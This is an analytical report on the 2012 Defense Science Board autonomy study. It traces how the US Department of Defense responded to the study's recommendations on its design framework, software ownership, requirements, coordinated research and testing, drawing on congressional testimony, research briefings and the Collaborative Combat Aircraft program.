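# Recommendations of the 2012 Defense Science Board autonomy report and how the Department of Defense acted on them

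## What the report recommended, and to whom

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board report, covers how the US Department of Defense designs, buys, tests and uses machines that do part of their work without a human at the controls. The Board was a federal advisory committee of outside experts, so it could recommend actions but not order them. Its task force on autonomy concluded that the armed forces were making too little use of capabilities they already had, and it recommended tasks for offices in the Pentagon, the military services and the intelligence agencies.

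### The Board and its standing

The Board was created in 1956 on the recommendation of the second Hoover Commission, according to the encyclopedia article *Defense Science Board*. Under the charter text in that article, it advised the Secretary of Defense, the Deputy Secretary, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, or USD(AT&L), who was the Pentagon's chief buyer. The 2012 report opens with a disclaimer that its recommendations do not necessarily represent the department's official position. Offices could adopt or ignore the advice.

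The Board is no longer a separate body. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the removal of all members of Pentagon advisory boards, except those appointed by the president or Congress, according to *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members* (Maher, 2025). The order was broad enough to include the Defense Science Board. On 29 January 2026 Hegseth approved its merger with the Defense Innovation Board, a similar panel. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, presented the merger as a cure for slow and overlapping committees in *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). In February its Federal Register notice, *Establishment of Department of War Federal Advisory Committee-Science, Technical, and Innovation Board* (Department of Defense, 2026), gave the new board the missions of both old boards,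 which the department would then terminate.

The successor board has much the same limits. Under the Department of War's *Charter Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* (2026), it works on written tasks from the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary or the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and its advice passes through that under secretary, "who may act upon" it. By April 2026 it had a chair, Mitch Nikolich, and a closed three-day meeting scheduled about test facilities at Kwajalein Atoll, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026).

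### The task force and its diagnosis

The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics commissioned the autonomy study on 29 March 2010. Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, an engineering research organization, co-chaired it. The ten other members included academics, retired senior officers, an official of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and employees of Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems.

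The terms of reference had nine items. The task force was to judge which technologies were ready, look for missed opportunities in the services' plans, weigh the effects on personnel, consider what adversaries might do with autonomy, and identify the barriers to its use, including the department's own buying process. It was also to deliver a roadmap for realizing the "battlefield potential" of autonomous systems as rapidly and efficiently as possible. The terms were written on the assumption that more autonomy would be good, so the task force was unlikely to report that the department had too much of it.

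Evidence gathering ended in October 2011. The co-chairs signed their covering memo on 11 June 2012 and the Board's chair forwarded the report on 19 July, so its most recent evidence was about nine months old when it reached the official who had requested it. The report became public around September, when the Federation of American Scientists noted its release in *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged*.

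The task force defined autonomy as a capability, or a set of capabilities, that lets a particular action of a system be automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing". The definition applies to single actions, so a drone that lands itself has autonomy in landing even if a crew on the ground flies the rest of the mission and makes every decision about weapons. The task force added that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level, and complained that the word "autonomy" made some military leaders think of computers taking uncontrolled action. Under this definition the main finding is fairly modest, since the proven functions that the co-chairs thought the services neglected were automated take-off and landing, waypoint navigation, path planning, and automatic return to base after a loss of communications.

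According to the task force, the number of deployed unmanned systems grew from 54 in 2001 to nearly 8,000 in 2011. The task force saw a problem in how they had been fielded. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently needed surveillance and protection from roadside bombs, so the services sent prototypes. No unmanned, autonomous system had formally completed operational testing (testing under realistic conditions of use) before it went to the field. Spare parts were often unavailable, maintenance plans were not in place, and troops often first learned to use the machines in combat.

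The task force admired what troops had improvised, such as arming the Predator, a surveillance drone. But the systems were brittle, coping badly with uses their designers had not foreseen, and the services compensated by using more people. The Air Force called staffing its unmanned platforms its most critical personnel problem. Each round-the-clock drone orbit needed 19 analysts to review its sensor data, and the task force expected new wide-area sensors to raise that number to as many as 2,000.

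Poor design was part of the reason. Acquisition milestones followed the hardware, and developers often treated autonomy software as an afterthought. Contractors owned most of the code, so the government had to go back to the original company for every improvement. Each service also ran its own research without coordinating effectively with the others.

The co-chairs also cited operators' lack of trust that a given system would work as intended. Parts of the report treat this as a problem of misperception, but operators had some grounds for caution. The same task force linked more autonomous platforms with new kinds of failure, including deaths from friendly fire, and had found that none of the fielded systems had passed formal operational tests. Several of the recommendations aim to raise trust, but only some would make the systems more worthy of it.

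The task force based its diagnosis on briefings, site visits and its members' own expertise. Six manufacturers, the military services and DARPA briefed it. These sources are good evidence of what engineers could build and what officers found frustrating, but weaker evidence of how much the neglected functions would have saved in practice.

### Recommendations and addressees

Besides USD(AT&L), the main addressees were the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, or ASD(R&E), who oversaw research across the department; the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, or JROC, the senior military body that approved what new systems must be able to do; and the Defense Intelligence Agency, or DIA. The table follows the detailed lists in the body of the report, except that the addressee for education and training comes from the executive summary because the detailed list gives none.

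| Subject | Addressee | Action asked |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The department as a whole | Drop "levels of autonomy", scales that rank a whole system by how much it does without a human, and adopt a reference framework for dividing tasks between people and computers |
| Research | ASD(R&E) with the services | Set up a coordinated program on human-machine collaboration, perception, teams of manned and unmanned systems, and testing |
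| Research | ASD(R&E) and the services | Set researchers challenge problems drawn from operational experience, and bring laboratories, universities and industry together on site |
| Workforce | The department as a whole | Recruit experts in artificial intelligence and software, and give them careers that will keep them |
| Requirements | The services and JROC | Create demand for autonomy from mission needs, feed back operators' experience, and use the framework when approving programs |
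| Acquisition | USD(AT&L) | Develop autonomy software separately from vehicles, with full government ownership; support common operator controls; make designers address the human role |
| Acquisition | Each service | Start at least one open software project, preferably for an existing platform |
| Testing | USD(AT&L) | Review test technology programs, including those of the Test Resource Management Center, which plans and funds test ranges and test technology |
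| Education and training | The services | Teach autonomy in military education, war games and exercises; spread lessons from recent wars; collect operators' feedback; build trust through training; invest in simulation |
| Adversaries | DIA and the intelligence community | Assess potential adversaries' capabilities and intentions |
| Adversaries | The services | Develop countermeasures, and let the enemy side in war games use autonomy without US constraints |
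| Adversaries | The services | Set up red teams, groups that play the adversary, to study US systems |

These lists set no deadlines and provide no funding. The co-chairs urged adoption "soonest", which is about as close as the report comes to a timetable. Only one item includes a number, the open software project for each service, so it is the only one an outsider could check by counting. Almost any department could claim in almost any year to have met goals like "improve the requirements process" or "strengthen the workforce". Two of the tasks went to the department as a whole, so in practice no particular official had to answer for them.

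Both covering memos were addressed to the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, not to the Secretary of Defense. This made sense because the Under Secretary had sponsored the study, and it suited the recommendations on acquisition and testing. It suited others less well, because the Joint Requirements Oversight Council handled requirements, the Defense Intelligence Agency handled threat assessments, and the services ran their own schools and exercises. The Under Secretary could pass on the recommendations in these areas and argue for them, but those other organizations had to carry them out.

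The Pentagon later reorganized the offices of USD(AT&L) and ASD(R&E), which makes it harder to trace who was responsible. The task force gave the research program to an assistant secretary, but in the successor board's 2026 charter the senior research official is an under secretary, one rank higher.

### Four lists of priorities

The Board and the task force also condensed the advice into four short lists of main points, and the lists do not agree. One of them is in the slides Murphy and Shields (2012) used to present the work, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*.

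| Recommendation | Briefing slides, June 2012 | Co-chairs' memo, 11 June | Board chair's memo, 19 July | Executive summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coordinated research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New test methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requirements reform | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tracking adversaries | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open software project | No | Yes | No | Yes |
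| Lessons of recent wars in education and training | No | No | No | Yes |

The co-chairs' memo and the executive summary each list six items, but the lists differ. Only the memo's list includes requirements reform, though the body of the report discusses it at length, and only the summary's includes the lessons of recent wars. The co-chairs' memo and the Board chair's memo both mention training that builds trust, under the item on testing. These differences may just be accidents of drafting. Still, an official who read only the Board chair's memo would have seen four priorities, none of them about adversaries or software ownership.

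The wording of the recommendations also varies. In the memos, USD(AT&L) is to "create" test techniques for autonomy. In the executive summary it is to establish a research program, and in the detailed chapter it is to review existing test technology programs. A review is much easier to complete than a new research program, so whether the department did what the Board asked depends partly on which version is used. In their slides, Murphy and Shields wanted acquisition programs tasked with assessing American systems' exposure to physical attack, jamming and cyber attack. The report says only that program managers and operators "should consider" these weaknesses, and it does so outside the formal recommendations.

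### The hearing of November 2015

The main public account of what the department did comes from a hearing on 19 November 2015, more than three years after the report. Three officials testified before the House Armed Services Committee's Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities. Greg Zacharias was Chief Scientist of the Air Force. Frank Kelley was the Navy's first Deputy Assistant Secretary for Unmanned Systems, whose office had formally opened that month. Jonathan Bornstein headed the Autonomous Systems Division at the Army Research Laboratory and was acting lead of the Autonomy Community of Interest, which coordinated autonomy research across the services.

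In his opening statement, James Langevin of Rhode Island, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called it "troubling" that the Board's report had found several hurdles to broad acceptance of autonomous systems in the department (House Armed Services Committee, *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems*, 2016). He also acknowledged progress since the report, citing a new study that Under Secretary Frank Kendall had commissioned in 2014, the new Navy office, and the place of autonomy in the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon's plan at the time for keeping a technological lead.

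The subcommittee's invitation asked Zacharias to comment on how the Air Force had implemented the recommendations. He told the members that the Air Force had been "very responsive". In his written statement for the hearing, *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems*, Zacharias (2015) wrote only that the Air Force's science and technology enterprise had been responsive, which leaves out the people who buy aircraft, train crews and write requirements.

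He went through the executive summary's six recommendations in turn. Requirements reform was not among them, so he did not address it. He declined to comment on two of the six, software separation and the tracking of adversaries, because other parts of the government were handling them. Most of his statement concerned research, which was his job. Neither Kelley nor Bornstein went through the recommendations in their opening remarks, and nobody testified for USD(AT&L), JROC or the DIA.

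The hearing is a useful source on the Air Force's laboratories but contains little about almost anything else. Zacharias knew the subject well, having briefed the task force for the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, but he was assessing his own service before the legislators who helped to fund it.

### What counts as acting on the report

There are three kinds of evidence of follow-up, and some are stronger than others. The most direct is an action that an official tied to the report, as Zacharias did when he wrote that the department's roadmap for autonomy research linked directly to the Board's second recommendation. However, a witness who has to show that his service followed some advice will naturally sort existing projects under its headings. The link shows that officials knew the report and used it to describe their work, but it does not prove that they would not have done the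 work without it.

Other actions fit a recommendation, although no official credited the report. The Navy's office for unmanned systems, for example, responded to a complaint about scattered effort that the Board had also made, and Langevin listed the office as progress since 2012. Kelley attributed it to the Secretary of the Navy's wish to focus and guide the service's work on unmanned systems, without crediting the Board. The Board may have helped make people receptive to such an office, but the same pressures could have produced both the office and the report.

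The task force reviewed several existing government projects on open software for unmanned vehicles and wanted the department to accelerate and expand them, so the existence of such a project after 2012 is very weak evidence that the department acted on the report. General enthusiasm for autonomy is also weak evidence, because it predated the report. In 2010, the Air Force study *Technology Horizons* named greater autonomy as the single most important theme for the service's future research. When the Air Force Research Laboratory commissioned an autonomy strategy in 2013, it had advice to follow from both its own service and the Board.

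## Design framework, requirements and software ownership

The Board's first recommendation was that the department stop ranking whole systems by "levels of autonomy". The task force thought these scales led engineers to design the wrong things. It offered a replacement framework, which it also wanted the department to use when setting requirements and buying software.

### The case against levels

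According to the Defense Science Board task force, most of the scales in use came from popular versions of early work by the engineer Thomas Sheridan for NASA. Sheridan had provided terms for describing how a person and a computer were sharing work at a given moment. The services turned them into development roadmaps, in which a vehicle starts at a low level and later models move to higher ones.

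A single level of autonomy cannot describe an aircraft, because a mission consists of many functions, often running at the same time, and people and computers can divide each one differently. A drone may hold its course unaided while an analyst searches its video by eye and a crew decides whether to use weapons. Its level of autonomy is then high for the first function and low for the other two, and the division may change a few minutes later.

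The task force also criticized the scales for drawing attention to the machine and away from the people working with it. A developer who has to reach the next level adds computer functions, and may neglect the displays that let an operator confirm what the computer is doing. The task force attributed the brittle designs and extra staffing it had found in the field partly to this habit. To commanders, the scales seem to end in a machine with no supervisor. The task force wrote that no system is fully autonomous, just as there are "no fully autonomous soldiers, sailors, airmen or Marines".

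The first argument is hard to dispute, but the second is a causal claim with thinner evidence. The task force did not compare programs that used levels with those that did not, and the hardware-centered buying process it criticized elsewhere could have produced the same brittle designs. The vocabulary of levels was also hard to give up. A sentence in the report's own chapter on testing begins "As the level of autonomy increases".

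### Three views of a system

Under the replacement framework, designers look at a system from three views and decide in each which tasks belong to people and which to the computer. The framework does not produce a score. The task force called it a "candidate" framework and expected the department to refine it. The covering memos urge the department to "embrace" the framework, but the detailed recommendation is to "develop" one, so it is unclear whether another scheme that exposed the same choices would have met the recommendation.

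The cognitive echelon view concerns who in the chain of command benefits from autonomy. Vehicle and sensor operators steer vehicles and point cameras, team leaders plan missions and coordinate several vehicles, and mission commanders assess the wider situation and allocate resources. Most existing autonomy helped the operators. Commanders and their staffs still matched dozens of aircraft, with different sensors and weapons, to dozens of targets largely by hand, although planning software was well suited to the job.

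The second view covers the mission from start to finish. Before a flight, software can plan routes and contingencies, and people can set limits on what the software may do. During the flight, it can check for failures and revise the plan. At the end, it can bring the aircraft home, land it and sort the data. Developers had put most of their effort into routine tasks in the middle of the mission, such as navigating along a planned route.

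The third view covers trade-offs across the whole system. The task force said autonomy expands what a system can do but, like a balloon, may burst if designers neglect any of five trade-offs.

| Trade-off | What designers must balance | Possible gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Best performance in expected conditions, and resilience in unexpected ones | More precise results in familiar situations | Brittleness |
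| Plans | Following a plan efficiently, and checking thoroughly that it still fits | Economical use of computing power | Persisting with the wrong plan |
| Impact | Centralized and distributed action | Decisions made at the right echelon | High cost of coordination |
| Perspectives | Local and global views of the battlefield | Suitable detail over a suitable area | Too much data and slower decisions |
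| Responsibility | Short-term and long-term goals | Trust, because risk management fits the mission's priorities | Breakdown of collaboration |

The task force's short definitions swap "impact" and "perspectives", but its own table and longer discussion agree with each other.

Its main worked example is the Predator and the drone operations around it. To illustrate fitness, it describes how planners had expected 20 orbits for reconnaissance and finding targets, but demand grew to 85 orbits, around the clock, with integrated sensor coverage. This exceeded the system's design capacity, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single orbit. If every orbit needed that many, 85 orbits would take 14,450 people, against 3,400 for the original 20.

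Under perspectives, growth in Predator data led to a 30 percent increase in analysts, yet only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. Under responsibility, the task force wrote that "30% of the costs" of operating the Predator could be reduced if the aircraft took off and landed itself.

The task force gave no source for these figures, and some support its argument better than others. It presented them as cases where added autonomy had unintended consequences, but the landing example concerns autonomy the Predator lacked, and the growth in orbits came from commanders' demand for more coverage. The data example is the most persuasive because it shows how an improvement in one place (more video) creates work elsewhere (more analysts), which an autonomy level assigned to the aircraft would not reveal.

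### Reception of the framework

At the 2015 hearing, the Air Force's chief scientist, Greg Zacharias, gave the fullest response. He wrote in his statement to the House Armed Services Committee that Air Force research efforts generally followed the framework, "if not explicitly acknowledging its specific structure and nomenclature". He then sorted existing work under the three views, placing planning aids, for example, at the mission level and a system that keeps F-16s from flying into the ground at the vehicle level.

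This is weak evidence of adoption, since good designers might do the same work without the framework. Zacharias described the trade-offs as "simply good systems engineering" and normally the job of the Air Force's acquisition arm. He named no program that had used the framework at approval, the stage where the Board most wanted it used.

He also wrote that researchers had embraced "flexible levels of autonomy", which change during a mission with the operator's workload and the system's competence. The Board had objected to giving a whole vehicle a permanent label, so the Air Force had arguably accepted the substance of the criticism while keeping the word "levels".

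The Navy's witness, Frank Kelley, told the House Armed Services Committee that people at the Office of Naval Research were "very receptive" to the framework. He added that it made a lot of sense when he thought about it, a remark that does not suggest his office was already using it. He described its three parts as a "cognitive level, a mission level" and a trade-space level, although the framework was meant to replace levels. James Langevin opened his list of topics by asking how to define autonomy, three years after the task force had called the debate over definitions a waste of time and money.

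The framework was still being cited two years later, in 2017, when Larry Schuette led the Autonomy Community of Interest, the cross-service research group. His briefing, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, opened with the Board's definition of autonomy and the three views (echelon, mission phase and trade-off), and credited both to the 2012 report. It used the framework only as an introduction and divided the research by technology.

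### Requirements for unfamiliar technology

The task force asked the Joint Requirements Oversight Council and the services to use the framework when they assessed designs at program approval, and to write operators' experience with current systems into future requirements. It wanted a "mission capability pull", in which military needs would create demand for autonomy and programs would no longer depend on engineers promoting what they could build.

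Few people in the requirements process had argued for autonomy, because few had operational experience with it. Early programs set out to show that an unmanned aircraft could collect intelligence, so designers concentrated on the aircraft and, to a lesser extent, the control station. During the wars, troops found other uses for drones, such as watching people plant roadside bombs and following them when they left, which helped expose the network behind the bombs. Arming the same aircraft let a crew identify a target and strike it without handing it over to another aircraft.

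Nobody had written requirements for most of this. Designers had also given little thought to which tasks a computer might take over to save staff, since the original systems were remotely operated demonstrators. The task force suggested that one operator could supervise several aircraft, that on-board health monitoring could reduce maintenance, and that software could help the analysts who processed sensor data, about a third of the staff supporting Air Force drones. It wanted people to keep making decisions such as weapons release. It also warned against the "Substitution Myth", the belief that a machine can replace a person without changing everyone else's work.

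Zacharias's reply did not cover requirements. Jonathan Bornstein, the Army's witness at the same House Armed Services Committee hearing, said it was very hard to write requirements for "a revolutionary technology in which you have no experience". Officers cannot specify how a robot should support a patrol until some patrols have tried working with one, but the normal process requires a specification before anyone builds the robot.

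The Army tried to get around this by having its training and doctrine centers give soldiers experimental surrogate systems during the Network Integration Evaluation and, starting in fiscal year 2016, under the Robotics Enhancement Program. The trials were meant to inform requirements as well as doctrine and tactics. *Army Ground Robotics Overview* (Mazzara, 2018) still listed the Robotics Enhancement Program in the Army's robotics portfolio.

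The Navy had a similar plan. Kelley said the service would repeatedly build prototypes, try them with sailors and Marines, and use the results to correct requirements early in a program. A new office for rapid prototyping would help run this process. In written answers after the hearing, he named the exercises that would include prototypes, among them RIMPAC and Unmanned Warrior, which was planned for October 2016 off Scotland.

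These efforts fit the recommendation's general aim but address a somewhat different problem. The Board mainly wanted the services to use the experience they already had from thousands of drones and ground robots, while the Army and Navy witnesses described ways to gain experience with systems that nobody had yet fielded. The Air Force came closest to the Board's request. Its laboratory had worked with drone crews on the shortcomings of Predator and Reaper ground stations, which Zacharias said had led to new concepts for controlling those aircraft and their successors. He also said the laboratory had a "long history" of such work, so the 2012 report probably did not start it.

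### Buying software apart from the vehicle

The software recommendations cover contracting in more detail than anything else in the report. The Defense Science Board task force preferred that a service first set up a program for autonomy software, separate from the purchase of the vehicle. That program would produce a government-owned package with an open architecture and published interfaces. An interface is the agreed form in which two pieces of software exchange information, such as a route in one direction and the aircraft's position in the other. The government would then supply the finished package to the vehicle manufacturer, as it might supply a radio or an engine.

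The task force recommended that the government have full ownership of the software, including the source code and the documentation another developer would need, even when a military service had to buy the vehicle and software together. Any contractor, laboratory or agency could then change the software without returning to the company that wrote it. For drones already in use, the task force suggested negotiating with the manufacturers for rights to the code, or redesigning the software to separate it from the aircraft. It also recommended that each service start at least one open software project, preferably on an existing platform.

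The task force reasoned partly that milestones designed for hardware do not suit the pace of software development, because developers can improve software in small steps. It endorsed an earlier Board proposal to deliver useful increments in 18 months or less.

Separate contracts for software and vehicles could worsen two problems that the task force identified elsewhere in the report. It criticized developers for treating autonomy as something they could add later, regardless of the vehicle's sensors and processing power. It also criticized the department for buying sensors separately from the systems that process their data, and called for "greater integration". The task force proposed developing the software first and supplying it to the vehicle maker, who would have to design around it. This does not fully resolve the conflict, because it works only if someone settles the interfaces early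 and gets them roughly right.

### Open architectures before and after 2012

The task force gave five representative examples of existing efforts of this kind. The Office of the Secretary of Defense had an open architecture for unmanned aircraft and a repository for sharing software. The Air Force Research Laboratory's Foxhunt program worked on controlling teams of different types of drones. The Naval Undersea Warfare Center had an architecture for underwater vehicles in which the government owned the code and paid industry to develop it. Another Navy organization had built a control unit for several kinds of vehicle, which was already in use with unmanned boats on the Littoral Combat Ship. The Army had a requirements document that focused initially on common controls for small drones.

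By a generous count, the Air Force and the Navy each had an open software project before the Board asked for one. The Board's word "initiate" implies a new project, but an official could still have pointed to Foxhunt and reported success without doing anything. The target therefore doesn't measure much, although it looks like the easiest one to check.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had given similar advice in 2009, when it recommended that the services take an open systems approach before starting any new unmanned aircraft program. In 2014 GAO wrote that the department had promoted open systems, particularly through its Better Buying Power initiatives of 2010, two years before the Board's report, and 2012. GAO also wrote that the Navy was ahead of the other services. Its examples included three unmanned aircraft systems and the P-8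 patrol aircraft.

A year after the report, progress was slow. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2013) found that the services varied in their use of open systems on the department's ten largest unmanned aircraft programs. In 2015 Zacharias declined to comment on the software recommendation, except to refer to "ongoing efforts" in the Air Force's acquisition branch. In written answers to the House Armed Services Committee, Bornstein listed the lack of an appropriate software architecture as one of the gaps that kept the Army from deploying autonomous convoys.

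The Navy described a more ambitious plan in its written answer. Its new offices for unmanned systems were preparing a strategy around a "common, multi-domain autonomy architecture" that would build on earlier projects and run on many kinds of vehicle. The Navy did not mention the Board or code ownership in the answer. It later developed the Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture, a set of standard interfaces for uncrewed vessels, which resembles the plan but has a narrower scope.

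Congress also adopted the principle in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2017, which required major weapon programs reaching certain approval points after 1 January 2019 to use modular open designs as far as practicable. The law covers weapons in general, and its provisions on replaceable parts and standard interfaces had many sources besides the Board's report. Schuette's 2017 briefing is more clearly linked to the report. It lists the separation of autonomy software from vehicles as a Board recommendation, which shows that the research community was still promoting the idea and crediting it to the Board.

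### Collaborative Combat Aircraft and code ownership

The closest match to the Board's proposal came more than a decade later, in the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program. The program's uncrewed jets are meant to fly with crewed fighters, and the service planned to field at least 1,000 by the late 2030s. In July 2024 it chose five companies to develop the autonomy software (Albon, 2024, *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen*). General Atomics and Anduril were building the aircraft.

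The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a government-owned standard for the interface between mission software and aircraft. In February 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* announced that Collins software was in flight tests on the General Atomics jet and Shield AI software on Anduril's. It presented the tests as proof that the service was not tied to one vendor. The announcement credited the service's current acquisition reforms and did not mention the 2012 report.

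Later flights were a harder test of the idea. Both companies' software has flown both aircraft, according to press reports listed on the standard's official portal, Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*. On one flight, Anduril's jet switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own in midair. This is possible because the mission software is separate from the code that keeps the aircraft safely in the air. The Air Force can therefore update the mission software without affecting airworthiness, according to Smith (2026) in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*.

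The contracts followed the same division. Mehta and Marrow (2026) reported in *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* that the Air Force chose both companies' aircraft for production in June 2026 while the software competition continued. The awards also covered mission software, according to D'Urso (2026) in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*. Novelly (2026), in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, counted six other companies competing on autonomy, but Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* counted three. In July the Air Force published A-GRA as a technical standard, according to its *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*.

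The Air Force now buys autonomy separately from the vehicle, under the slogan "Mission Autonomy Sold Separately", and has published the interfaces. The Board wanted the government to own the software, whereas A-GRA gives it control of the connection between the software and the aircraft. The companies offer their own named products, such as Shield AI's Hivemind and Collins's Sidekick. Open Arsenal describes a marketplace of competing software with non-proprietary interfaces, which would still allow private ownership of everything behind those interfaces. A set of undated U.S. Air Force slides lists "open-source, standards-compliant autonomy" as an aim, but that does not establish who holds rights to the code now flying.

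The difference matters when the Air Force wants to change one part of a package. Suppose that Hivemind performs well except in planning routes around a new kind of radar. If the government owned the source code, an Air Force laboratory or a rival company could rewrite the route planner. If it controlled only the interface, the Air Force would have to ask Shield AI for the change or replace the whole package with a competitor's. The threat of replacement is real and should hold down prices and delays. But switching packages also requires testing the new software and training operators to use it, so the threat is weaker than a midair switch makes it look.

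Private ownership may encourage companies to invest more of their own money in software, since they can keep it and sell it elsewhere, and competition among several finished products could serve the Air Force better than one government package that nobody has a commercial reason to improve. Under A-GRA, the government no longer depends on the original developer when choosing software, but it still depends on that developer to change a product unless the contract includes rights to the source code.

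## Coordinated research and new test methods

Separating autonomy software from the vehicle makes it easier to change, but someone still has to develop and test the improvements. The Board's task force assigned the research to the department's research chief, ASD(R&E), and the services, and the testing to its acquisition chief, USD(AT&L). The department organized the research fairly quickly, largely because much of the organization already existed, but testing proved harder.

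### The research program

The Defense Science Board task force complained that the department was "not aggressively pursuing fundamental capabilities". It asked for a joint program in six technologies: perceptual processing, planning, learning, human-robot interaction, natural language understanding, and coordination among several machines. The program was to emphasize natural interfaces and trusted collaboration with people, perception in a complex battle space, large teams of manned and unmanned systems, and testing.

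The task force also wanted researchers to work on challenge problems drawn from operations, at regular on-site meetings with universities, laboratories, industry and military operators. The executive summary gives the purpose of these meetings as letting designers hear directly from the people who use their machines, but the detailed recommendation gives a separate purpose, discovering how adversaries might use small, cheap unmanned vehicles.

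Some later work loosely fits the idea. Jonathan Bornstein told the House Armed Services Committee in 2015 that the Army Research Laboratory had spent two years on Open Campus, which let academics and small companies work beside its own scientists. He also described a research group with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that was writing challenge problems on manned and unmanned forces working together. He did not credit the Board with either effort, and he did not mention operators in his account of Open Campus, though the task force had particularly wanted them at the meetings.

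### Four research areas

The services coordinated this research through the Autonomy Community of Interest. It belonged to Reliance 21, the department's system for coordinating science and technology, and Bornstein called it a "grass roots" organization. Its four research areas closely resemble the Board's four emphases, but they also match a list the department was using before the Board reported.

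| Department's list, 2011 | Board's emphases, 2012 | Community of Interest, 2015 and 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine reasoning and intelligence | Perception and situational awareness | Machine perception, reasoning and intelligence |
| Human/autonomous system interaction and collaboration | Natural interfaces and trusted human-system collaboration | Human/autonomous system interaction and collaboration |
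| Scalable teaming of autonomous systems | Large-scale teaming of manned and unmanned systems | Scalable teaming of autonomous systems |
| Testing and evaluation, verification and validation | Test and evaluation | Test, evaluation, validation and verification |

The 2011 list comes from *DoD Priorities for Autonomy Research and Development* (Stone, 2011), slides dated October 2011 for an industry conference that November. Morley Stone led the department's Autonomy Priority Steering Council, whose members included Bornstein. Both men later led the Community of Interest. The slides also list research solicitations that were already open to companies and universities.

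In a written statement to the House Armed Services Committee, Greg Zacharias, the Air Force's chief scientist, said that the Board had recommended a coordinated effort in these four areas, which he called by the Community of Interest's names. The Board did not originate the scheme, since Stone had used two of those names word for word nine months before the report came out. The task force was still gathering evidence in October 2011, so ideas could have passed in either direction, and its endorsement may have helped the researchers defend their plans.

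The researchers used the report. Bornstein's March 2015 briefing to industry and Schuette's in 2017 open with the same slide about the report. The slide lists the framework, the separation of software, and new test techniques, but it omits coordinated research, the recommendation closest to the group's own work.

Bornstein put the department's autonomy research budget for fiscal year 2015 at $149 million. Judging by the order of the labels on the chart, about $73 million went to human interaction, $51 million to perception and reasoning, $13 million to teaming, $9 million to testing and $3 million to general work. If that reading is right, testing got 6 percent of the money, although the Board had made it one of four emphases and the subject of a separate recommendation.

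Bornstein also listed seven "enduring gaps", among them robust machine learning, natural communication between people and machines, and ways to assess systems whose behavior changes as they learn. Schuette's list two years later was identical, so the group did not consider any of the gaps closed. The laboratories may still have made progress, since two years is a short time in basic research and briefers reuse slides.

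### The Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative

The clearest example of new funding after the report was the Autonomy Research Pilot Initiative (ARPI). According to Zacharias, in late 2013 the department set aside $15 million a year for three years, and its own laboratories competed for the money. Seven projects won, receiving an average of a little over $2 million a year each. Zacharias presented ARPI as part of the Air Force's response to the Board's research recommendation.

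Bornstein's briefing gives the state of the projects in March 2015, well before the funding was due to end.

| Project | Lead | Aim | Reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting Priming Effects | Navy | Use context to help machines recognize objects as people do | Tests under way; the team expected recognition to improve by 8 percent |
| Privileged Sensing Framework | Army | Combine human and machine judgments, weighted by confidence and by the consequences of error | Method developed; work begun on estimating trust from operators' decisions and bodily signals |
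| Adaptive Collaborative Sensing | Air Force | Let three small drones find and track targets without a user's help | First simulations and live tests done |
| Autonomous Squad Member | Army | Let a ground robot choose a new goal when something unexpected happens | Early version of the reasoning software |
| Air Combat Missions | Air Force | Help a pilot manage unmanned wingmen | New mathematical treatment of interception by several aircraft; cockpit simulation in development |
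| Intelligent Adaptive Hybrid Control | Air Force | Let an operator supervise many vehicles through high-level commands | Shared test environment set up and displays designed |
| Collective Defeat of Hard and Deeply Buried Targets | Not given | Attack protected underground targets | Not given |

Intelligent Adaptive Hybrid Control matches the project that Zacharias called IMPACT, a planner for teams of air, ground and sea vehicles. Its central idea was the "play", borrowed from team sports. If something trips a sensor on an air base's fence, for example, the operator calls a play for investigating an intrusion, and the software proposes which vehicles to send and by what routes. The operator can accept the plan, change its details or steer a vehicle by hand. Software agents help with the reasoning, and the system reports its actions to the operator.

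IMPACT responded unusually well to two of the Board's complaints. It addressed the number of people needed for each vehicle, and it gave Air Force, Army and Navy laboratories a common test environment when the services were accused of working separately. After ARPI, the five-country research group developed a version called Allied IMPACT and tried it with uncrewed vehicles at Autonomous Warrior, a 2018 exercise in Australia. The system was still far from being ready for ordinary units, but it had progressed further than many laboratory projects do.

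Bornstein placed the seven projects at roughly levels 3 to 5 on the department's nine-point scale of technical readiness. Those levels run from a laboratory proof of concept to components tested in fairly realistic conditions, so the initiative was unlikely to field equipment by itself. His chart lists the projects under perception, human interaction and teaming, and none under testing.

### Recruiting and keeping experts

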